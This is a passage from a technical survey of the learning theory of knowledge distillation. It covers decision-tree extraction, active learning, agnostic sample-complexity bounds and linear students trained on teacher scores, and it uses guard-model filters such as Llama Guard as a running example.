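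The first phase collects candidate paths. It starts with the empty path and extends it by every feature, with either answer, which gives 200 candidates for 100 features. For each candidate, the algorithm fits a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether an input passes all the tests on that path. It discards candidates that the probe predicts poorly, extends the rest by one more test, and repeats. With 100 features, there are about 2.5 billion possible conjunctions of up to five tests, so the method depends on discarding most of them early. Boix-Adserà proves that this works by showing that a network with small weights can represent only a limited number of conjunctions of a given length, however many features there are.

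In the second phase, the algorithm uses real inputs to estimate how often each remaining conjunction holds and what the teacher decides when it does. It then uses dynamic programming to assemble the tree that agrees with the teacher most often, building the best large tree from the best smaller ones.

The running time is polynomial if the inputs are uniformly distributed. For other distributions, it also grows like 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree, so the method is efficient only for shallow trees.

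To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 features, five for each depth from two to five, and trained a network on each. The networks learned from 100,000 examples, or from a million for trees of depth five. The implementation departs from the proof by keeping a fixed number of the best conjunctions in each round. Some of the results:

| Depth | Conjunctions kept per round | Agreement with the true tree | Probes | Share of all possible probes |
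|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 100% for all five trees | 48,894 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five trees | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 94% to 100% | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

With enough probes, the algorithm recovered nearly every tree after testing a tiny share of the possible conjunctions. This supports the hypothesis for networks that learned from a tree, where an exact copy exists by design. It's much weaker evidence for a guard model, because nobody has reason to think a guard model computes a small tree. Boix-Adserà considers decision trees "almost certainly insufficient" for distilling a large language model, and suggests richer students, such as a large memory combined with a small circuit.

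### Choosing which inputs to label

A trainer without access to the teacher's weights may still be able to choose which inputs the teacher labels. This helps most for the teacher with a single cut-off between 0 and 1. Reducing the disagreement to 0.1% takes about 1,000 random labels but only about ten chosen ones, because each chosen label can halve the range that contains the cut-off, and ten halvings shrink it by a factor of 1,024.

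The trainer can do the halving on real inputs instead of invented ones. It draws 1,000 inputs, sorts them by value without running the teacher, and repeatedly halves the sorted list. After the teacher has labeled ten of them, the trainer knows all 1,000 labels. This works for any input distribution. The trainer still needs about 1/ε inputs but runs the teacher only about log₂(1/ε) times. Researchers call this *active learning*.

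Halving also helps when a rule depends on only a few of many features. Suppose the teacher's decision depends on 5 of 100 yes/no features. Boix-Adserà notes that learning such a rule from noisy random examples probably takes on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations. A trainer who can choose the inputs starts with two that get different decisions. The trainer changes half of the features in which they differ, so that the first input matches the second on those features, and runs the teacher on the result. The new input's decision must differ from that of one of the original two, so the trainer repeats the step with that pair. After about seven tests, this finds one feature that matters. Recovering the whole rule takes on the order of k·log(p) + 2^k·log(1/δ) runs of the teacher, where k is the number of relevant features, p is the total number, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.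 In the example, this is a few hundred runs, up to a constant factor.

For linear classifiers, Balcan and Long obtained a logarithmic rate with an algorithm that works in rounds:

1. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the labels it has so far.
2. It draws new inputs and discards those far from this classifier's boundary, without running the teacher on them.
3. It asks for the teacher's decision on the inputs inside a band around the boundary, until it has on the order of d new labels.
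4. It halves the width of the band and starts again.

If two linear classifiers differ by a small angle, nearly all the inputs on which they disagree lie in a narrow band around the boundary of either one, and the width of that band is proportional to the angle. Labels from outside the band would therefore add very little. Each round halves the disagreement, so the total number of labels is on the order of

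(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε))·log(1/ε).

This is close to optimal, since Balcan and Long prove a lower bound of order d·log(1/ε). With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, and ignoring constants, the trainer needs about 10,000 labels instead of a million. At the Llama Guard recipe's 3.4 prompts per second, labeling takes about 50 minutes instead of three and a half days. As with the cut-off, the trainer still has to draw about d/ε inputs, because it discards almost all of them in the later rounds. The method is useful when prompts are plentiful and the teacher is slow, as is the case with many guard models.

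The result has conditions that a real filter may not meet. The teacher's rule must be linear in the student's features, although limited label noise does little harm. The distribution of inputs must be log-concave or nearly so, which allows one cluster or a few overlapping ones, but not widely separated ones. The boundary must also pass through the center of that distribution, so at least 37% of inputs lie on each side. A teacher that flags one prompt in a thousand is far from meeting this last condition.

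### Samples near the teacher's boundary

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*. They created new training inputs close to the teacher's boundary instead of selecting existing ones. They started from an image that both teacher and student classified correctly and picked another class as the target. They then changed the image in small steps, following the gradient of the teacher's scores, until the teacher's decision switched to the target class. They discarded the image if it ended up in a third class or if ten steps weren't enough. The student learned to match the teacher's scores on these *boundary supporting samples* as well as on the ordinary images.

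They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a teacher with 92.55% accuracy. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Student | Trained alone | Ordinary distillation | With boundary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| ResNet14 | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| ResNet20 | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |

For the smallest student, boundary samples doubled the gain from distillation. Using images with random noise instead barely improved on ordinary distillation (86.73% accuracy), so the benefit depends on where the extra inputs lie. The advantage of boundary samples over ordinary distillation was larger when Heo and colleagues trained on only part of the images, down to a fifth of them.

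These results don't show a logarithmic rate, because the accuracies are measured against the true labels and the comparison doesn't hold the number of teacher runs fixed. A single boundary sample can take ten gradient steps through the teacher, while an ordinary image takes one run. Heo and colleagues also had to phase out the boundary samples over the first three quarters of training, because keeping them to the end made the students worse. This may be because these images don't come from the distribution on which the student is tested. The method also needs the teacher's gradients, and it doesn't carry over directly to text, because words can't be changed in small continuous steps.

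### A region that is hard to find

Searching near the boundary requires knowing roughly where the boundary is. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher flags only those in a short interval of width ε = 0.1%. The student's class consists of all intervals, so it contains the teacher's rule, and its VC dimension is only 2.

If we divide the range into 1,000 slots of width 0.1% and the interval fills one of them, testing an input in a wrong slot gives the answer "harmless" and rules out only that slot. No strategy is guaranteed to find the interval in fewer than 999 tests, and if every slot is equally likely, the search takes about 500 tests on average. Random inputs take 1,000 tests on average. Choosing the inputs therefore reduces the average number of tests by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 100 for the single cut-off.

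Until the trainer finds an input that the teacher flags, it can do no better than a student that passes everything. This student disagrees with the teacher on only 0.1% of inputs but misses every input that the teacher flags. After that, halving works again. Even if the interval can begin anywhere, seven more tests locate one of its ends to within 1/128 of its width, and the trainer can then work out the other end if it knows the width.

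Linear students can have the same problem. If the inputs lie evenly on a circle, a straight line can cut off a short arc anywhere, and finding one arc among 1,000 takes as many tests as finding one slot. Balcan and Long's condition that the boundary passes through the center rules out these cases.

One known example from the flagged region saves the trainer most of this work. For guard models, such examples can come from collections of harmful prompts or from generated prompts like those in *HarmAug*, though each example only helps with the region it comes from. The slot argument also assumes that the trainer sees only the teacher's decision, so a near miss looks the same as any other miss. If the trainer can see the teacher's score, and the score rises steadily as the input approaches the interval, a handful of scores is enough to find it.

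## Students too simple to copy the teacher

In the survival argument, the trainer discards a student at its first mismatch with the teacher. If no student in the class matches the teacher everywhere, a large enough transfer set leaves no survivors, and the trainer has to find the student that is wrong least often. That can take many examples even if the class has only two students.

Suppose that every input belongs to region A or region B, and that the teacher flags all of them. One student flags only A and the other flags only B. If A receives 50.5% of traffic and B receives 49.5%, the student that flags A is better, because it disagrees with the teacher on 49.5% of inputs, which is the approximation gap τ, while the other disagrees on 50.5%. A trainer who knows all three rules exactly may still not know which region receives more traffic, and can find out only by counting the inputs that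 fall in each.

In a sample of n inputs, A's share exceeds B's by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 1,000 examples the standard deviation is 3.2%, and the trainer picks the better student only 62% of the time. That rises to 84% with 10,000 examples and 99% with about 54,000. If the class contained the teacher's rule, the survival bound for two candidates would require only 530 examples for the same accuracy and confidence. When the students' rates of disagreement with the teacher differ by ε, finding the better student takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, as in the biased coin problem, even though no label is noisy.

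The comparison is hard because the two students differ from each other on every input, while their rates of disagreement with the teacher differ by only one percentage point. If two students differ on a share q of inputs and one is better by ε, it takes about q/ε² examples to tell which is better. When one student is the teacher's own rule, the other is wrong wherever the two differ, so q equals ε and it takes about 1/ε examples. In the example with two regions, q is 1 and ε is 0.01, so it takes about 10,000.

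The slow rate is a worst case over distributions. If the shares stay at 50.5% and 49.5% while n grows, the chance of picking the wrong student is at most e^(−n/20,000), so the expected excess error falls exponentially. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves an exponential rate for every finite class when the distribution is fixed. This includes a linear student with 1,000 weights of 16 bits, which has 2^16,000 possible settings. However, the decline may start very late, because the best setting may be only very slightly better than the second best.

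### When every label is known

*Learning a Classifier When the Labeling Is Known* (Ben-David and Ben-David, 2011) studies this problem for arbitrary classes. The learner knows the correct label of every possible input but not how often each input occurs. It receives an unlabeled random sample and must return a classifier from the class that is nearly as good as the best one. A trainer who can run the teacher without limit is in the same position.

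They proved that the number of samples can depend on ε in only three ways: the learner needs no samples, on the order of 1/ε, or at least on the order of 1/ε². Each case, as Boix-Adserà summarizes the result, corresponds to a combinatorial property of the class. For a given teacher and a countable set of inputs, comparing which inputs the students get wrong explains where the three cases come from:

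| Samples | What the students' mistakes look like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | One student's mistakes are also mistakes of every other student | The teacher flags values above 0.5, and students can only use cut-offs of 0.6 or higher |
| At most about 1/ε | Every finite set of inputs has such a student, but it may be a different one for each set | The teacher passes every whole number, and student i flags every number above i |
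| At least about 1/ε² | Some finite set of inputs has no such student | The two regions |

In the first example, the student with cut-off 0.6 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, as is every other student. The student with cut-off 0.6 is the best choice for any traffic, even if τ is 10%, so a positive gap doesn't by itself slow learning.

The perfect-distillation argument about prompts of limited length works almost unchanged in the middle case, except that the student for each finite set is the best one in the class instead of an exact copy of the teacher.

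In the last case, the best student for the finite set depends on how often each input in the set occurs. Under some distribution, two students tie for best, and a small shift in probability either way makes one of them better. The trainer has to detect that shift from counts of the inputs.

Linear students fall into the last case whenever the teacher's rule isn't linear on some finite set of inputs. Suppose there are three inputs on a line, and the teacher flags the outer two and passes the middle one. A linear student can get any two of them right but never all three. Some linear classifier gets each input right, so no mistake is shared by all linear students. A student whose mistakes were shared by all the others would therefore have to make no mistakes, which no linear student can do here. Choosing a class as simple as linear classifiers doesn't avoid this case unless the teacher is linear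 too.

### Labels that are fixed but irregular

Ben-David and Ben-David's learner has to return a member of the class. Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, dropped that requirement but let the learner see labels only for the inputs in its sample. A fixed rule, which may be outside the class, produces the labels. They argue that such deterministic labels are realistic for data with a huge number of features, which together almost determine the label.

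In this setting, two classes with the same VC dimension can have different rates. The rate depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members differ. For example, students that flag one whole number and pass all others have diameter 2, because any two of them differ on exactly two inputs. Students that flag everything above a cut-off on the real line can differ on infinitely many inputs, so their diameter is infinite. Both classes have VC dimension 1. As Ben-David and colleagues restate the 2014 results, about K/ε examples are enough if the diameter is finite, and at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² are necessary if it is infinite.

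With a finite diameter, the learner can memorize the teacher's answers. Suppose regions A and B each consist of a single input. After eight examples, the learner has seen both inputs with more than 99% probability, and it can return a table that matches the teacher on both. A trainer who must choose one of the two students still needs about 54,000 examples for the same confidence. Ben-David and Urner proved that such a difference can occur at any capacity. They describe classes that a learner can learn from about d/ε examples, up to logarithms, while every method that must return a member of the class, as when a filter's form is fixed in advance, needs on the order of d/ε².

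With an infinite diameter, memorizing doesn't help. In the region where two students differ, the teacher's labels may be as irregular as coin tosses that slightly favor one student. Each input's label is fixed, but if the region contains enough inputs, hardly any input appears twice in the sample, so the learner can't distinguish these labels from noisy ones. The network that labels one cat in five as a dog, with no visible pattern, is one such teacher.

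Ben-David and colleagues improved the bound for finite diameters from K/ε to about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, again up to logarithms, and constructed classes for which no learner does better. Their method picks the student with the fewest mismatches on the sample, then replaces that student's outputs on the sampled inputs with the observed labels.

The cube root comes from a balance between counting and memorizing. Suppose two students differ on a region of K equally common inputs, and one is right on a slightly larger share of them, by a margin γ. The learner can find the better student by counting how often each is right, which takes about 1/γ² examples from the region. It can also memorize a share γ of the region, which makes up for choosing the wrong student and takes about γK examples. The hardest case is the γ at which both methods take the same number of examples. With K = 1,000,000, that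 is γ = 1%, and either method takes about 10,000 examples from the region. For the choice to matter at ε = 0.1%, about 10% of all inputs must fall in the region, so the learner needs about 100,000 examples in total, or K^(1/3)/ε.

For a class with d = 1,000 and the same diameter, the new bound gives about 10 million examples at ε = 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the older bound K/ε gives a billion. Neither bound is much use for text, because two linear filters can differ on most of the roughly 10^143 possible texts of 100 characters, and even the cube root of that number is far too many examples to collect. A filter could still memorize a list of exceptions, but the list would help only with prompts that recur exactly.

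The slow rate applies in full to linear students with real-valued features. Ben-David and colleagues express the older lower bound through a variant of the VC dimension that counts large sets of inputs instead of single inputs. The class must be able to give every input in a set the same label, for every possible combination of labels across the sets. Linear classifiers can do this for d sets if each set is a ball around one of d inputs that they can label in every way, and the balls are small enough that the boundaries producing those labelings don't cut through them. In the worst case, a linear class therefore needs on the order of d/ε² examples up to logarithms, even if the trainer may return any classifier, including a vote of several students.

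### Having the teacher's weights

When a class can match the teacher to any accuracy, a trainer with the teacher's weights needs only ln(1/δ)/ε inputs, whatever the class's capacity. In the general problem, which Boix-Adserà calls *agnostic distillation*, the trainer again has the weights and should return a student within ε of the best in the class, however large τ is. Having the weights may not reduce the number of inputs needed for this.

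His lower bound extends the example with two regions to m pairs of inputs. The teacher passes everything, and each student flags one input in every pair, which gives 2^m students. In each pair, one input is slightly more common than the other, and the best student flags the rarer one. If ε is at most 1% and there are fewer than m/(20,000·ε²) samples, then for every algorithm there is some such distribution on which it has at least a 1-in-70 chance of returning a student that is worse than the best by ε or more. The constant is very loose. For a single pair and ε = 1%, the bound is half a sample, whereas the direct calculation gave thousands. But the dependence on m and ε is the same as in learning without the weights, because the only difficulty is learning which inputs are more common. With infinitely many pairs, no finite number of samples is enough.

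In other cases the weights do help, and Boix-Adserà proposes a candidate for a number that would, like the VC dimension, separate the easy classes from the hard ones. A trainer who knows the teacher can ignore any student whose mistakes include all the mistakes of another student. If the remaining mistake patterns have VC dimension d′, then on the order of (d′ + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples are enough. When the class contains the teacher's rule, only that rule remains and d′ is zero, however rich the class is.

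But d′ can also greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. Suppose the teacher passes every whole number, and student j flags only the number j. No student's mistakes include another's, so the trainer can't ignore any student. Yet the trainer can succeed without samples by picking j at random from the first 1/(εδ) numbers, because most of them must each receive little traffic. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, the trainer picks from 100,000 numbers. Boix-Adserà adds students with arbitrarily complicated mistakes to a class of this kind, which makes d′ infinite, and the same method still works.

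No dimension that one can verify on finitely many inputs and students characterizes agnostic distillation. The VC dimension is of this kind, since d inputs and 2^d classifiers that label them in every possible way are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least d. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that agnostic distillation is equivalent to using a random sample to find a set in a known family that has nearly the highest probability. Here, each set consists of the inputs on which one student agrees with the teacher. The impossibility follows because Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues had shown in 2017 that for some families, the standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether any finite sample is enough. This result concerns rather exotic infinite classes and doesn't prevent useful bounds for linear filters.

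### How the gap sets the rate

The results so far are for the worst τ. A small gap should do less damage than a large one, and the formula q/ε² shows how much less. Two students can differ only on inputs where one of them disagrees with the teacher. If the better one disagrees on a share τ and the other on τ + ε, then q is at most 2τ + ε, and telling them apart takes at most about

2τ/ε² + 1/ε

examples. Solving for ε gives an excess of roughly √(2τ/n) + 1/n. In a class of capacity d, the best student has many rivals, any of which may look better by chance, and ruling all of them out costs a factor of about d. Up to constants and logarithms, the student's disagreement with the teacher is then at most

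τ + √(τd/n) + d/n.

Suppose a guard model flags two kinds of harmful prompt, each about 0.5% of traffic, and the student is only large enough to learn to flag one of them. The two kinds together make up about 1% of traffic, so q is 1%. If one kind is more common by 0.05% of traffic, finding out which takes about 40,000 examples. With the same gap, it would take 4 million if the two kinds made up all of the traffic.

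For d = 1,000 and a million examples, with all constants set to one, the terms are:

| Gap τ | √(τd/n) | d/n | Disagreement | Examples to get within 0.1% of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 12 million |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 102 million |

At the Llama Guard recipe's rate of 3.4 prompts per second, labeling the numbers of prompts in the last column would take about 3.5, 40 and 350 days.

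The square root becomes the larger of the two terms once n exceeds d/τ, which is 100,000 examples for a gap of 1%. At that point the bound is 3τ, and no amount of data can bring the disagreement below τ. So once the slow rate begins, more examples can reduce the disagreement by at most a factor of three, and a richer student will usually help more.

Suppose a richer student, with ten times the capacity of a simple one, reduces the gap from 1% to 0.1%. With 100,000 examples, the simple student's bound is 3% and the richer student's is 11.1%. With a million examples, both bounds are 1.4%, and with 10 million, the simple student's is 1.1% and the richer student's is 0.3%. These gaps are invented, and in practice nobody knows τ in advance. Training on scores doesn't remove the problem, because the student that best matches the teacher's scores may not be the one that best matches its decisions.

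Recent work has determined which of the logarithms hidden in the bound are unavoidable. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy studied the obvious method, choosing the student with the fewest mismatches. Its guarantee has an extra factor of √ln(1/τ) in the middle term, which is about 2.1 when the gap τ is 1%. They proved that for some classes, every method that returns a member of the class must incur this factor, as long as τ is below a certain constant and at least a constant times (d/n)·ln(n/d).

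Their hard case needs no label noise. The teacher flags all of about d/τ inputs, while each student passes exactly d of them. Some set of d inputs is slightly less likely to appear than the rest, and the best student passes exactly that set. The trainer's best strategy is to pass the inputs that appear least often in the sample, but some of the more common inputs also appear rarely by chance, so the trainer can pass the wrong ones. Having the teacher's weights wouldn't help, since the teacher flags everything. For a student of fixed form, the term √(τd/n) is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, even with a fixed teacher that the trainer knows completely.

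A trainer who is allowed to use a classifier outside the class can avoid the extra factor. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm searches for two nearly optimal classifiers that differ on many inputs. Where they differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so both have a lower error rate on the inputs where they agree. The algorithm repeats the search within those inputs until the remaining error is small or all the nearly optimal classifiers are similar, which makes them easier to compare. It then trains one classifier for inputs on which the two classifiers in every pair agree, and another for the rest. This method multiplies the last term of the bound by ln⁵(n/d). With d = 1,000 and a million examples, this factor is about 15,700, which is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

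That weakness matters most when τ is small, because the last term then dominates. Mathiasen and colleagues credit Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas with a bound of the optimal order for gaps up to about d/n. The bound multiplies τ by a constant greater than one, but for such small gaps the excess is no larger than d/n, so the order stays optimal. Mathiasen and colleagues' own learner has a bound without logarithms for every gap and doesn't require τ as an input, but it generally returns a classifier from outside the class. These advances change little for a filter that has to remain a single linear classifier, and the logarithm they remove matters much less than the gap.

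### Moving the slow rate to unlabeled data

If a simple student needs the many labeled examples that the slow rate requires, it matters who supplies the labels. *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time* (Urner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2011) considers a learner that has few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, and must predict quickly. It proposes training an accurate but slow predictor on the labeled data, using it to label the rest, and training a fast predictor on the result. Boix-Adserà describes the paper's contribution as general sufficient conditions under which this method reduces the number of labeled examples needed. The paper examines these conditions for linear classifiers and for nearest-neighbor rules, which label an input according to the most similar stored examples.

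The triangle inequality gives a simple version of such a condition. Let τ now be the smallest error against the truth in the fast class, and let the slow predictor's error be e. The best fast predictor disagrees with the slow one on at most τ + e of inputs. If the second stage adds an excess of ε, the final error is at most τ + 2e + ε. Human labels are necessary only to make e small. If the slow class contains the true rule, that takes about d_slow/ε examples, while training the fast predictor directly on human labels takes about τ·d_fast/ε² when τ is well above ε. The detour saves human labels if

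d_slow < (τ/ε)·d_fast.

The slow class can therefore be richer than the fast one, up to a limit. Ignoring constants, for a fast filter with 100 weights, a slow class of capacity 1,000, τ = 10% and ε = 0.1%, direct training takes about 10 million human labels, while training through the slow class takes about a million. If the fast class contains the true rule, direct training already has the fast rate, and going through a richer class saves no labels in this calculation.

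Unlabeled data doesn't always help a learner. The University of Waterloo's *The Use of Unlabeled and Weakly labeled Data in Classification Tasks* lists negative results from 2009 and presents the 2011 work as a case where the benefit can be proved. The second stage still learns at the slow rate. In the example, the slow predictor has to label about 10 million inputs, which would take 34 days at Llama Guard's speed.

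## A linear student given a linear teacher's scores

If a linear teacher and a linear student use the same features, the approximation gap is zero, and the student can achieve the fast rate d/n from the teacher's decisions alone. Phuong and Lampert proved that a student trained on the teacher's scores even becomes an exact copy of the teacher once it has as many examples as weights.

### Solving for the weights

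Each input x consists of d features drawn from a distribution with a density, so the features vary continuously. The teacher multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, w\*·x, is the logit, and the teacher flags the input if the logit is at least zero. Its score is σ(w\*·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, so it flags inputs that score at least 0.5. The student has its own weights w, which start at zero. It minimizes the cross-entropy between its scores and the teacher's by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, until the weights stop changing.

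If n is at least d, the student's weights converge to w\* with probability 1. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so each score determines its logit, and each logit gives a linear equation, w·xᵢ = w\*·xᵢ, in the d unknown weights. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the student satisfies all n equations. Because the inputs come from a density, any d of these equations are independent, so w\* is the only solution.

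Suppose the teacher has two weights, 2 and −1. It scores the input (1, 0) at 0.88 and (1, 1) at 0.73. The logits are 2 and 1, so the first weight is 2 and the two weights add up to 1, which makes the second weight −1. The student can work out that the teacher passes (0, 1), although the teacher flagged both examples. From the two decisions alone, the student would have learned only that the first weight and the sum are not negative.

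When d = 1,000, a student trained on a thousand scores agrees with the teacher exactly, while one trained on a million decisions still disagrees on about 0.1% of inputs, according to the rate d/n. A student that has learned w\* also agrees with the teacher on inputs from any other distribution. The transfer set doesn't need to contain any flagged inputs, so the rarity of the flagged region doesn't itself increase the number of scores needed, whereas finding a rare region from decisions on random inputs can take very long. A filter for rare inputs would need an offset, which is one more unknown and takes one more example.

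*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes the same threshold for logistic regression with several classes. The student identifies the teacher once the matrix of inputs becomes invertible. If the teacher memorized arbitrary labels, the student then reproduces them even for examples it never saw.

The theorem allows unlimited training time, which matters when n is close to d. With 1,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent typically converges more than ten million times more slowly in the worst direction than in the best one. With 2,000 inputs, the ratio is only about 34. When there are barely enough examples, it is therefore better to solve the equations directly. The theorem also assumes that the inputs have a density, which excludes some common text features, such as word counts. If a word never occurs in the transfer set, the equations do not determine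 its weight.

### Fewer examples than weights

If n is smaller than d, many weight vectors satisfy all the equations, and the starting point determines which of them gradient flow reaches. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(1/n) · Σ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) · xᵢ,

where yᵢ is the teacher's score on input xᵢ. This is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a student that starts at zero always remains a weighted sum of the inputs, or in geometric terms, within their span. Only one solution lies in the span: the projection of w\* onto it. In the example with weights 2 and −1, a student that has seen only (1, 1) ends up with the weights 0.5 and 0.5. It reproduces the score of 0.73 but flags (0, 1), which the teacher passes.

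Phuong and Lampert also cover deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices but compute the same functions as a single layer. When n is at least d, these students recover w\* exactly. With fewer examples, they come arbitrarily close to the projection if their initial weights are small enough and meet two technical conditions.

To bound the disagreement for n < d, Phuong and Lampert measure the angle between each input and the line through w\*. The angle is 0° for an input that points along the teacher's weights, in either direction, and 90° for an input on the decision boundary. Let p(θ) be the probability that a random input has an angle of at least θ. Then for every β between 0° and 90°, the student's expected disagreement is at most

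p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ.

The proof depends on a lemma called *strong monotonicity*: adding examples never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's weights, w\*. The cosine of this angle is the length of the projection of w\* onto the span of the examples, divided by the length of w\*. A new example either enlarges the span or leaves it unchanged, and a vector's projection onto a larger subspace is at least as long as its projection onto the smaller one.

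For a fixed β, a share p(β) of test inputs have an angle of β or more, and the bound counts all of them as disagreements. Any other test input is less than β from w\* (or from −w\*, if the teacher passes it). Suppose that at least one transfer example has an angle below 90° − β. A student trained on that example alone would have weights along the same line as the example, on the teacher's side, and therefore less than 90° − β from w\*. By the lemma, adding the other examples can't increase this angle. The test input is then less than 90° from the student's weights (or from their opposite, if the teacher passes it), so both models put it on the same side. The student can therefore disagree on this input only if all n transfer examples have angles of at least 90° − β, which happens with probability p(90° − β)ⁿ.

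Phuong and Lampert derive two rates from this bound. If no inputs have an angle of β or more, the first term vanishes and the disagreement is at most γⁿ, an exponential rate, where γ = p(90° − β). With γ = 0.9 and 100 examples, the bound is about 0.003%. If every input lies less than 45° from the line, choosing β = 45° makes γ zero, and a single example is enough for perfect agreement.

The second rate is for inputs that become rarer toward the boundary without leaving a gap. Suppose that p(θ) ≤ (1 − θ/90°)^κ for every θ. The share of inputs within an angle t of the boundary is then at most (t/90°)^κ, which is the margin condition for angles, with κ as its exponent. The expected disagreement is at most

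(1 + (ln n)^κ)/n^κ.

For n = 100, this is 5.6% if κ = 1 and 0.22% if κ = 2. The disagreement is zero once n ≥ d, so both rates matter only for n < d.

The published corollary is more general. It allows p(θ) ≤ c·(1 − θ/90°)^κ and multiplies the final bound by c, but the proof drops this constant from both terms, and in the second term it should appear as cⁿ. Since p(0°) is always 1, c must be at least 1, and even with c = 1.1, cⁿ is about 14,000 at n = 100. The proof therefore establishes the rate only for c = 1. Choosing a different β doesn't fix this in general, because with c > 1 the condition allows distributions with no inputs near the teacher's direction, and for these the original bound can stay above a fixed positive number however large n is.

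### The geometry in high dimensions

Setting c = 1 is a strong assumption. For κ = 1, it requires at least 11% of inputs to lie within 10° of the line through w\*, which means that this one direction accounts for at least 97% of their squared length. If the features are 1,000 independent Gaussians of equal variance, any one direction accounts for 0.1% of the squared length on average, and 99.4% of inputs lie more than 85° from the line. For such features, the bound is practically 100% for every n below 1,000.

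In this case, the projection leaves an angle between student and teacher whose cosine is about √(n/d), and the two disagree on a share of inputs equal to that angle divided by 180°. The disagreement is 40% with 100 examples, 25% with 500 and still 10% with 900, then drops to zero at 1,000. For inputs without a preferred direction, almost all of the benefit of scores therefore comes when the equations become solvable.

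Phuong and Lampert's experiments use fewer training examples than the input dimension d. In the first, they generated inputs in 1,000 dimensions with angles that follow the polynomial condition exactly, and trained students on 20 examples. The disagreement fell as κ increased, as the theory predicts. The corollary guarantees a disagreement of at most 20% for κ = 1 and 2.5% for κ = 2. Gaussian inputs with equal variances would give about 45%, so this result depends on the unusual alignment between the inputs and the teacher.

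The second experiment used real images, the handwritten digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 784 pixels each. The teacher was a logistic regression trained on separate data, and the students had 100 examples. Phuong and Lampert took the solution that gradient descent finds and added random vectors perpendicular to all the training inputs, up to 90 times as long as the solution itself. The resulting students still matched the teacher's scores on the transfer set perfectly, but their disagreement with the teacher on new images generally grew with the length of the added vector. When there are fewer examples than weights, the student therefore needs the bias that comes from starting at zero as well as a fit to the scores.

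For the third, they used 100 dimensions, five examples and κ = 1, and averaged over 1,000 transfer sets. They compared students trained on scores, students trained on hard labels, and students with smaller random vectors added. For each type, they estimated monotonicity, or how often an extra example brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The types for which this happened more often also disagreed less with the teacher. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, since nobody can change monotonicity directly while keeping everything else the same.

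The lemma is also limited to angles, and a smaller angle doesn't mean less disagreement for every distribution. Tilting the decision boundary slightly through a dense cluster can change more decisions than tilting it a lot through empty space. Regularization can also create exceptions. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies predictors that mix the outputs of a teacher and a student, both trained with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty stays fixed, adding unlabeled inputs doesn't necessarily reduce the mixture's error against the truth.

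### Very wide networks

Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, applied the same geometry to neural students so wide that training hardly changes any single weight. The output of such a network is approximately its initial output plus a weighted sum of fixed features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The student is then a linear model with one feature per weight. It usually has far more features than there are examples, so only the projection case applies. Ji and Zhu assume that this linear model can express the scores it has to learn.

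They show that Phuong and Lampert's bound is useless here. The features of a random input are almost perpendicular to the weights that the student should learn, and for networks with the common ReLU activation, the bound is exactly 100%. The bound is weak because the proof uses only the best single example and ignores what the others add. Ji and Zhu's own bound uses the angle ᾱₙ that remains after all n examples:

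disagreement ≤ p(90° − ᾱₙ).

A student whose weights are off by an angle ᾱₙ can disagree with the teacher only on inputs within that angle of the boundary. This bound is tighter, but it can still be far too high. With 1,000 independent Gaussian features and 990 examples, the remaining angle is about 5.6°. More than 99% of inputs lie that close to the boundary, but the student disagrees on only about 3% of them.

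The bound also doesn't prove a fast rate, because it doesn't establish how quickly ᾱₙ shrinks. Ji and Zhu extrapolate from their measurements of students trained on scores alone that the bound falls like n^(−b/2), where b depends on the task and the training settings. This is faster than 1/√n only if b is above 1, and they are not certain that it is. In their experiments with a perfect teacher, the disagreement fell as a power of n, and fell fastest when the student learned from scores alone, without true labels.

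True labels slow this student's learning because they add a jump to the function it has to learn. Suppose the training loss gives the teacher's scores a weight of 95% and the true labels 5%, with no other adjustments. The student's target on each example is then 0.95 times the teacher's score, plus 0.05 if the true label is "harmful". At the boundary, where a perfect teacher's score passes smoothly through 0.5, this target jumps from 0.475 to 0.525. Ji and Zhu measured the difficulty of a target by how fast the learned weights grow as examples are added. The growth tapers off for smooth targets but continues for noisy ones. Stopping the teacher's training early also made the student's task easier, because it gives smoother scores.

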